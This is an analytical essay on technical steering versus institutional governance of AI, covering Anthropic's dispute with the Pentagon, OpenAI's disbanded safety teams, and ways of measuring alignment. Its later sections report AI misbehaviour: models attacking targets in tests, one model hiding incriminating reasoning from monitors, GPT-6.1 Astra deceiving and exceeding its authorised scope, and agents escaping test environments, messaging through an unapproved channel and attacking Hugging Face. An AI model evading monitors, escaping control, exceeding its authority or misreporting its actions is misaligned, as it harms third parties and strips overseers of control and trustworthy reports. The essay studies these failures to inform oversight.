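The government argues that Anthropic can train Claude to refuse things, that it objects to certain uses, and that a future Claude might therefore refuse those uses when soldiers depend on it. The first claim is true of every developer, and Anthropic had openly stated the objections in the second. The third is weak because a company can write its objections into a contract rather than train them into a model, and Anthropic had put these two limits in a contract that it had no technical means to enforce. The refusals at the CDC came from the commercial version of Claude, which Anthropic had not adapted for government work.

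The department's worry doesn't depend on bad faith, however. Training a model on broad values is meant to shape its behaviour in situations nobody listed in advance, so it may produce refusals nobody planned. Tests before installation would catch the common ones but could miss one that appears only during a war. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". These are good reasons for a military to test thoroughly and keep a second supplier. They would apply to any model that someone else has trained, including one from a company that accepted every clause the department wanted.

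The majority described restrictions in the model and restrictions in the contract separately, but counted them together when it assessed the risk. The wording of the 2018 law made this easier because it covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product, as well as sabotage it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's own words described different threats. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. The ruling could also discourage developers from publishing the values they train into a model, because future opponents could quote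 what they publish.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company objects that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for such a prediction. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime.

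### Two questions about one mechanism

Technical steering and institutional governance are separate questions, because completely answering one leaves the other open. Even if Claude Gov carried out every order perfectly, Anthropic and the department would still disagree about who decides whether to use it for surveillance of Americans. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", somebody would still have to find out whether Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer. The people who can answer these questions also need different evidence.

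The mechanisms are much harder to separate. When a grader marks a refusal as correct, the mark helps train the model and also extends a rule about what people may do with it. Someone who counts institutions as part of alignment could ask why two terms are needed for one act. One reason may be that people can check whether a mechanism enforces a rule without judging the rule itself. A lorry's speed limiter enforces a traffic rule by controlling the engine, but a mechanic can test whether it cuts in at 90 kilometres an hour without judging whether 90 is the right limit. The mechanic should repair a limiter that fails, but if the limit is too high, a better limiter will only enforce the wrong speed more reliably.

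The lorry comparison understates how hard the two are to separate in AI. The lorry's limit is a number the mechanic can look up, but the training team often has to decide what a rule means while teaching it. Engineers therefore make some governance decisions, whether or not this is part of their formal role. Keeping the technical and governance questions apart won't prevent this, but it makes these decisions easier to notice and refer to someone with the authority to make them.

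Whether to put a limit in a contract or in the model is also a governance decision. A contract binds the customer who signed it, and the parties can waive it. Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders suggesting that the department could phone for an exception to one of the limits, which he took as a demand for a role in approving operations. A trained refusal applies to everyone who has that version of the model, including people over whom the developer has no authority, and nobody can waive it by phone. A developer might choose a trained refusal, and a customer might fear one, perhaps because it is also much harder to break unnoticed than a promise in a contract.

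A developer that tells the public its model "cannot be used" for mass surveillance might mean that the contract forbids it or that the model refuses. For Claude Gov, Anthropic could have promised only that the contract forbade it.

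## Whether the framing changes what is researched and staffed

The wording of a mission affects an organisation's work only if it influences whom managers hire, which projects get computing power or what researchers study. OpenAI has left an unusually full public record of such decisions, because between 2023 and 2026 it reorganised four teams whose tasks the company or the team leaders had publicly described.

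### The Superalignment team's charter

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, which the company thought could arrive within the decade. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) served as the team's charter. Its central question was "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" OpenAI admitted it had no answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on people to judge a model's answers, and people can't reliably judge the work of a system far more capable than they are.

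The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align more advanced systems. To train it, the team would have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, an approach known as scalable oversight. A person who can't check a million-line program might still be able to check one suspicious passage that another model has pointed out. The team would also study whether a model that behaves well on tasks people can check behaves equally well on tasks they can't.

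Software would then search the trained model's behaviour and internal workings for problems. Finally, the team would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

OpenAI set a goal of solving the "core technical challenges" within four years and said that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced other researchers. Ilya Sutskever would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The company also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

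The charter treats institutional governance as a separate need from technical steering. Just before the central question, OpenAI wrote that managing the risks would require "new institutions for governance" as well as a solution to the alignment problem. It left misuse, economic disruption, bias and several other risks to existing work elsewhere in the company. The charter gives the new institutions no staff, budget or deadline, but it was an announcement about one team, and OpenAI's leaders published a separate proposal on governance that year.

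The framing matches the recruitment. OpenAI called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited machine learning experts to apply even if they had never worked on alignment. If it had described the same danger as a failure of countries to restrain one another, it would presumably have advertised for lawyers and arms control specialists. But the description and the job advertisements probably came from the same earlier decision about what to work on, so the match does not show that one caused the other.

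### What became of the 20%

AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that, when the team started, Leike called the pledge the largest investment in alignment anyone had ever made. Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the pledged amount, citing six anonymous people familiar with its work. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

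OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", and one of Kahn's sources said nobody ever explained to the team how to calculate it. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power for each of the next four years. The readings this source mentioned would work out roughly as follows.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
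|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 |

The pledge gave OpenAI a lot of discretion over how much computing power the team received. The team lasted about ten months, so on the last reading OpenAI owed it almost nothing before it closed. The 20% was also a share of a fixed base, so if OpenAI's computing power had doubled, the pledged amount would have been only 10% of the new total. And OpenAI had pledged the power to the problem, calling the team its "chief basic research bet" and expecting other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their use as well.

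In practice, the Superalignment team's computing power came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews. Kahn reported that senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests, and that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

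It would help to know how often other teams' requests for computing power failed. At an event in October 2025, Joshua Achiam, who then led another OpenAI team, said that researchers throughout the company, including those on safety, routinely complained of having too little (OpenAI, 2025, recording). If managers were turning everyone down, the refusals would suggest scarcity more than a low opinion of alignment, though they would still show that the pledge gave the team no special protection.

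Some of Kahn's sources instead said the team had lost its patron. Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and stopped coming to work after Altman returned. Five sources said the team's access to computing power then got worse, and that nobody else on the team had the standing to argue for it. Another said the problem had existed from the start.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other teams. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported Altman's reply that Leike was right that OpenAI had much more to do. Altman and Brockman then described an approach that emphasised testing models under development over theories about future ones. The company told Axios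 that it had begun merging the team into its wider research weeks earlier, so in this case the new description followed the change in staffing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that about 16 of roughly 30 staff working on AGI safety remained by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He suspected that many of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and unready for the consequences. This is one critic's count, and some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record.

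### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team had a broader task. Its leader, Miles Brundage, advised OpenAI's executives and board. In his October 2024 post *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage distinguished the company's readiness to look after increasingly powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI. He thought neither was ready. Policy staff had also built part of the company's process for checking its models. The policy research team Brundage had led before started OpenAI's programme of outside testers and wrote its first system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and risks.

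When Brundage left, OpenAI broke up the team. Its economists went to work for the new chief economist, the other staff joined various teams, and some projects went to a team called Mission Alignment. Brundage's reasons for leaving included limits on what he could publish and a wish to be less biased. He considered some limits reasonable in a company and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too much for him. He also thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with a financial interest in them. A clearer charter would not have removed that conflict of interest, because the team would still have been studying how to regulate its own employer.

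Altman announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, its purpose was to promote the company's stated mission. OpenAI dissolved the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam, its leader, became "chief futurist".

Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, described a very different team, which OpenAI had formed to keep its models safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. This would make it a technical steering team. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*, a job advertisement for the separate Alignment team, uses almost the same words to describe that team's work, which is to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values".

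Other evidence also supports Platformer's account. OpenAI (2026) described Achiam's job as "defining and evangelizing the mission", and the work described for that job does not involve training models. He said he had worked on international security, how philanthropies could use AI, and risks that existing safety frameworks might miss. He had started in technical safety research but came to think that some questions required "negotiation with society as a whole about what counts as acceptable risk". In October 2025 he was explaining OpenAI's new corporate structure to the public, and his team had been organising meetings with philanthropists and academics.

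Panda's article therefore very likely misdescribes the team, perhaps because the two teams have similar names. Here the wording affected outsiders' understanding rather than staffing. A reader would conclude that OpenAI had dissolved a group of engineers who made its models behave, when it had dissolved a small team concerned with the mission and its consequences. The error also obscures the fact that, after AGI Readiness, a second team working on some of the same broader questions was gone. Achiam planned to continue that work as chief futurist with one colleague, but he had left the company by August.

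### Preparedness and an argument over a word

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to track and protect against catastrophic risks from its models, including cyberattacks, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. This work combined steering and governance, because the team's measurements of what models could do informed decisions about safeguards.

The team changed leaders often. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025 and become an intern on a healthcare team. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company had by then put "all governance" under its internal Safety Advisory Group and divided the rest of the work among teams for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI had thus separated the two tasks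 in its organisation chart, assigning decisions to one committee and measurements and engineering to several teams.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added a spokesperson's denial, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". OpenAI said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

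Both sides agree that senior staff in different teams are now responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether this still counts as a team. Someone checking whether OpenAI still does the work should therefore ask who runs the tests for each risk and who combines the results, because they would learn little from whether the team's name is still used.

| Team | Main task | Dates | Where the work went |
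|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Steering systems more capable than people | July 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI's wider research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Until October 2024 | The chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the mission and studying AI's wider effects | September 2024 to early 2026 | Other teams and the chief futurist |
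| Preparedness | Measuring catastrophic risks and planning safeguards | Late 2023 to July 2026, or later by OpenAI's account | Separate leaders for each risk, under the head of safety |

OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, which had a narrow technical charter, and also AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, which had broader tasks, so neither kind of remit protected a team. The mission in OpenAI's Charter stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain why a team existed one year and not the next. Preparedness lasted longest, possibly because OpenAI's published framework required tests before each major release, whereas no release depended on the other three teams' work. This explanation is a guess based on only four teams at one company.

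### One team or many

An organisation can break up a safety team without doing less safety work. Brockman said that the 2026 changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. TNW set out the argument for this, which is that warnings can be filed and forgotten in a central team because the people who write the assessments do not build the models. Experts who spoke to The Information after Superalignment closed also thought that keeping the team apart from other researchers might have been a mistake, partly because separation can set the two groups against each other.

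Axios noted in 2024 that Google and Meta had also spread out their safety staff. Critics of such changes argue that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. The Superalignment team at OpenAI counts against this view, since it was a dedicated team and its members said it got too little of either. But that doesn't show that its researchers would have had more computing power if OpenAI had spread them out from the start.

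A better argument for a dedicated team is that other people can find it. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. An outsider would probably find it even harder. Spreading safety work across teams also leaves fewer people who can notice a danger that combines two risks, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to obtain dangerous biological data.

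Soon after the reported break-up, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold. So the new arrangement, or someone within it, could still slow a model's development. TNW reported that OpenAI had not disclosed who made the decision, which makes it hard to credit either way of organising the work for the slowdown.

### How a description becomes a job

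The framing may have more influence on how individual teams choose their problems. OpenAI says in a job advertisement that its Alignment team focuses on risks "that we can quantify" and where its efforts can make a tangible difference. Successful applicants will design experiments, build evaluations and study how well people can supervise models. A doctorate in computer science or a similar field is an advantage.

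OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a narrower team that studies "intent alignment" through instruction-following, honesty and robustness, alongside broader work on values. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* advertises a role in a group that would identify and measure the risks of future misaligned AI well before it could do harm.

The Trustworthy AI team's work overlaps with governance. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI*, the team studies questions such as how the public could help choose a model's values, and aims to make "nebulous policy problems" technically tractable. To study how a model should answer questions about abortion, for example, the team could survey thousands of people, train a model on the results and measure how closely its answers match them. It couldn't run a similar experiment on whether OpenAI should decide whose answers count.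 A team that has to make problems tractable will tend to pick the first question, even if its members think the second matters more.

Technical teams reasonably prefer problems they can solve, but an organisation that assigns all its policy problems to such teams risks working only on the parts that can become experiments. A handful of job advertisements can't show whether this has happened at OpenAI, which also employs lawyers and policy staff.

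### What researchers publish

Published papers allow a broader comparison. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used an OpenAI language model to pick out papers on safety and reliability, and found 795 with academic authors and 383 with corporate ones. For most comparisons they divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

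Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, and universities 12%. Companies' generative AI papers averaged 78 citations each, against 22 for universities', so the topics companies choose probably influence the field a lot. Corporate safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities had come to do most of the work on ethics and bias.

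Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and problems that appear after release. About 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones matched. The table shows their counts as matches per thousand papers because the universities published more than twice as many papers overall.

| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
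|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these subjects. That is fair in absolute terms, since only six corporate papers dealt with behaviour such as persuasion, and none from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. But the companies' shortfall relative to universities is mainly in medicine, misinformation and finance. On accuracy, they published twice as large a share as the universities did. Customers quickly notice when a model invents a court case or writes broken code, so we would expect this pattern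 if companies mainly study the faults that cost them sales.

The counts are rough. A keyword search misses a paper about X-rays that never mentions hospitals or clinicians, and it includes papers on reward hacking (when a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it), which is often a problem of training rather than use. The researchers left out system cards, where companies often discuss risks such as persuasion. They could only count published work, and they note that Google DeepMind may be publishing less to protect its competitive position. A company might also study how customers use its model without publishing the results.

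The study also uses "AI governance" unusually broadly, to include technical research on making models safer and more reliable, so most of the work it counts is technical steering. The category closest to institutional governance is disclosure, audits and standards, with 15 academic papers and 7 corporate ones out of about 5,100. This count may be too low, because the researchers searched for terms such as "language model" and may have missed work by lawyers and political scientists who use other words.

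### Incentives or words

Strauss and colleagues blame these gaps on commercial incentives and on what they call "x-risk" ideology. They argue that people worried about an existential catastrophe see the model itself as the source of danger, and so study the model more than the products built on it. The study did not test this framing explanation against the commercial one.

Universities do not sell chatbots, yet they published only slightly more than companies about what happens after release. If incentives alone explained how little companies publish on this, the gap should be much larger. Framing could explain why it is small, since academics may have adopted the same idea of what safety research is. But Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold nearly all the data on how people use deployed models. A university researcher who wants to study addiction to chatbots may be unable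 to get the conversations.

The commercial explanation fits OpenAI better. No customer in 2023 was waiting for a method of aligning superintelligence, so the team's mission supported no product. Its members say it then lost the competition for computing power. In 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman was telling staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, according to TNW. Commercial incentives could explain both the failure to keep the original pledge and its wording, since a grand pledge helps to recruit scarce researchers and reassure politicians.

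It is less clear why a purely commercial company would have named an exact percentage, since doing so made the shortfall easy to report. Some of the company's leaders probably meant what they said. Sincere belief can change wording and staffing at the same time, even in organisations that sell nothing, as when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lost confidence in technical alignment and turned to policy. Brundage accepted that incentives sometimes encourage safety, but he thought it irresponsible to rely on them for unfamiliar or unlikely dangers.

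Dated records of budgets and staff numbers would help distinguish these explanations. If a company rewrites a team's charter and the team's computing power changes only afterwards, the new wording might have caused the change. If the budget changes first, as staffing seems to have done when OpenAI closed Superalignment, the new wording more likely describes a decision managers had already made.

Comparing companies would provide stronger evidence. Suppose two developers each devote 4% of their papers to problems that arise after release. One adds "responsible use" to its mission, and two years later its share is 7%. The other keeps its old mission, faces the same customers and lawsuits, and reaches 6%. Most of the first developer's increase would then have happened anyway, and the new wording could account for at most one percentage point. Even that point might be explained by a new chief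 executive who changed both the mission and the research.

Lawsuits offer another way to test whether mission statements change research. Parents have sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, over teenagers who formed romantic attachments to its bots. If AI companies start publishing research on such attachments soon after cases like these, without changing their missions, liability is a likelier cause than the mission statements. The counts by Strauss and colleagues end in March 2025, but anyone could extend them with the same search terms.

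The effect of wording on recruitment would be the easiest to test directly. A laboratory could advertise the same job, with the same duties and pay, as "alignment research" in one version and "research on the safe use of AI" in another, and show each potential applicant one version at random. If the first attracted mostly computer scientists and the second also attracted doctors and lawyers, the wording would have changed who applied, though managers would still decide whom to hire.

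## What would count as success

A mission needs evidence that would show whether the work had succeeded, because even a well-staffed team can fail. OpenAI set its Superalignment team a four-year deadline, but few missions are that definite. People who confine alignment to a system's behaviour would judge success by how rarely the system misbehaves, while those who include institutions would also ask who used the system, whom it harmed and whether anyone stepped in.

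### Measuring behaviour

The simplest measure of steering is how often a model does something it shouldn't. OpenAI published several such rates for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. In one set of tests, people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Another test gave models extremely hard or impossible tasks in a simulated environment, with tempting targets nearby that a model could attack instead of doing its work. Sol, running without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

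A fixed test can find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines such tests with monitoring during training and use, and with adversarial audits that put a model under stress. Monitoring can also miss violations. If a developer monitors 60% of its models' work and the monitors catch 90% of the violations there, it will learn of only 54 in every 100 violations, assuming that they are equally common in monitored and unmonitored work.

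A fall in the number of warnings could mean that a model misbehaves less or that it hides its misbehaviour better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information there. If Sol commits 100 violations and the monitors catch 80, then 40 warnings for a successor could mean that it commits 50 violations and the monitors catch the same share, or that it still commits 100 but hides them well enough that the monitors catch only 40.

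OpenAI saw the evasion mostly in tests where it had told the model to evade its monitors, so the improvement is probably at least partly real. A critical review on LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, asked the company to say "better on the evals" if that is what it means.

Outside testers also got a less favourable result. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in its simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. The earlier models had set a low baseline. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) had reported 19 unauthorised actions in the institute's hacking tests, only two of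 them by Sol and most of the rest by Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI and the institute used different simulations, so both could be right about Astra. OpenAI's description of it as the company's "most aligned model to date" is therefore hard to interpret without the tests behind it.

### Measuring decisions

For governance, one could count the releases an organisation delays or refuses, the misuse it stops, the incidents it reports and the outside checks it passes. These counts are even harder to interpret than error rates, because the same number can indicate success or failure.

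| Change | Encouraging explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More releases delayed | A more careful committee | Worse models |
| More accounts closed for misuse | Better detection | More misuse |
| More incidents reported | More openness | More incidents |
| More outside checks passed | Sounder practices | Easier checks |

*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its training pause in August 2026, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. OpenAI may have paused out of caution or because its models had become more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, and Anthropic may have continued because it was well prepared or because it was complacent. An outsider would need to know what each company had found in its tests to choose between these explanations.

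The same difficulty arises with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk case that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed models at other times. Not For Private Gain (2026), which tracks whether OpenAI keeps the promises it made to state attorneys general during its restructuring, found this encouraging but noted that the public knows little about when or why the committee acted. The two delays show that the committee uses its power, but not whether it delayed the right models.

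How long a company takes to disclose an incident is often more informative than how many incidents occur. Jackson writes that when OpenAI's agents gained access to Australian government medical data, the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. Such a delay is bad whether incidents are common or rare, and anyone can measure it once the dates are public.

Outside checks are most valuable when the assessors can see what the company sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices. In November, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would work on site to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Passing such an assessment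 would be better evidence than passing the company's own tests, but the subjects OpenAI lists do not include who buys the models or for what purpose.

### Ten thousand harmful answers a day

Suppose people have a billion exchanges a day with a model that is harmless 99.999% of the time. It still gives 10,000 harmful answers a day. Suppose 8,000 of those come from 10 million exchanges through accounts with powerful tools and unvetted owners. The other 990 million exchanges produce the remaining 2,000.

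The developer could halve the error rate for everyone through better training. It could also halve risky access by closing half of the unvetted accounts, assuming all of them are equally used and equally dangerous.

| Change | Exchanges a day | Harmful answers a day | Harmful answers per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 million | 10,000 | 10 |
| Error rate halved | 1,000 million | 5,000 | 5 |
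| Risky access halved | 995 million | 6,000 | 6 |
| Both | 995 million | 3,000 | 3 |

In this example, better training prevents more harmful answers than closing the accounts, because it also reduces errors on the ordinary accounts. But the developer may not know how to halve the error rate, whereas it could close the accounts immediately. Closing them would also prevent 5 million exchanges, of which 4,996,000 would have been harmless.

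When the developer closes the accounts, harmful answers fall from 10 to 6 per million even though the model hasn't changed. A company that called this an improvement in alignment would be crediting steering with a success of governance. Growth in use can also hide an improvement in the model. If the error rate halves and use doubles, the model is better but people still get 10,000 harmful answers a day.

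An error rate this low is also hard to measure before release. A test of 54,000 exchanges would probably find no harmful answers whether the true rate was one in 100,000 or one in 200,000, so it could not reliably distinguish the two. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 test exchanges with no failures, because (1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 is about 0.05. The test exchanges would also have to resemble what real users ask.

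Neither the error rate nor the amount of risky access measures how severe the harm is. Of the 10,000 answers, 9,999 could be insults and one could help a poisoner. Both numbers also miss harm from answers that look harmless. If the interior ministry uses the model to track opposition meetings, every report may be accurate and polite, and the ministry may be a fully vetted customer, so the 10,000 would not include its surveillance.

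### Safety outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a general explanation for such gaps in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024. They argued that most safety questions can't be answered without knowing where and how people will use the model. A phishing email, for instance, may only ask its reader to open a link before a deadline. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so the only way to make sure that a model never writes a phishing email is to stop it from writing emails.

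They found the same problem with biological weapons and disinformation. Most of the questions asked by someone building a biological weapon would be about general biology, and a model that never wrote anything false could still supply true stories for someone else to present misleadingly. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A model that has to judge each request without its context will therefore help some attackers and refuse some innocent people, however well its developer trains it.

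Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attackers use a model's output, such as in email scanners. They also think misuse is easier to detect afterwards, from an account's whole history of perhaps hundreds of requests, than by judging each request as it arrives. They want outside organisations to lead testing of what attackers could do. A developer has little reason to build the strongest attack it can, because it might then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model capable of that attack.

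Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about misuse. They consider it weaker for accidents, and accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful in any context. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements against either do not help. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded, so they and O'Keefe disagree mostly about how many exceptions there are.

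*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use. They might assess a self-driving car, for example, for a particular road layout, speed limit and range of weather. Work on frontier models usually considers dangers, such as a model's ability to evade human control, without reference to any application. A claim about a car on dry motorways is narrow enough to check, but the same approach is harder to apply to a chatbot because nobody can list all the settings in which people will use it.

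Developers have since given their models and safeguards some of the missing context. Astra refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts OpenAI considers high risk, and OpenAI's safeguards can use information from several conversations. This weakens the claim that a model must judge requests without context, although Astra still can't check whether a ministry has a warrant. It also supports the wider argument, because the context comes from the system OpenAI built around the model.

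Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people treat safety as a property of models partly because it would make accountability simple. A company would be liable if and only if its model broke a safety guarantee. If safety depends on the setting, someone has to divide responsibility among the developer, the customer and whoever runs the email scanner, and they think no one yet has a good understanding of how to do that.

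### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests of a model's behaviour can still determine whether it is released. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

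GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, an advantage that OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

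The decision was a success for governance after a failure of steering. It came the day before OpenAI's DevDay event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI's rule-makers acted on a behavioural result even though this went against the company's short-term interest, which is better evidence of working governance than published principles are.

However, comparing a model with its predecessor is a weak standard by itself. If a new model only has to behave as well as the last one, every model in a series could pass while still attacking things it shouldn't. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale when the AI Security Institute published its findings about the model, on the same day that OpenAI shelved Astra's successor.

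Jackson thinks OpenAI was right not to release the model but should not have been the one to decide, because developers have strong financial reasons to release their best models and a competitor might decide differently. One reader replied that only the company that made the model can decide not to release it. That is largely true today, but Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and block unsafe ones. OpenAI also said it would build later versions on the same base model while fixing the faults, and outsiders have to trust it to do so safely.

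### The Hugging Face incident

Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its staff had missed several chances to stop misbehaving models. During internal tests of hacking ability, agents (copies of models that can act on their own) escaped their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence of events from public statements.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
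|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents exchanged messages through an unapproved channel | A team noticed in May but missed the significance |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation | They advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | It patched the server and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| A weekend in July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | It took a week to realise that its models were responsible |
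| 21 July | Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and told law enforcement | It disclosed its models' part in the attack |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them carried out over 17,000 actions in the attack. Four other services, which OpenAI did not name, were also victims, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

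Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was a failure of steering. It was also a failure of governance, because people had the information on 27 June and decided to let the evaluation run. Either a better-behaved model or a different decision that day might have prevented the attack.

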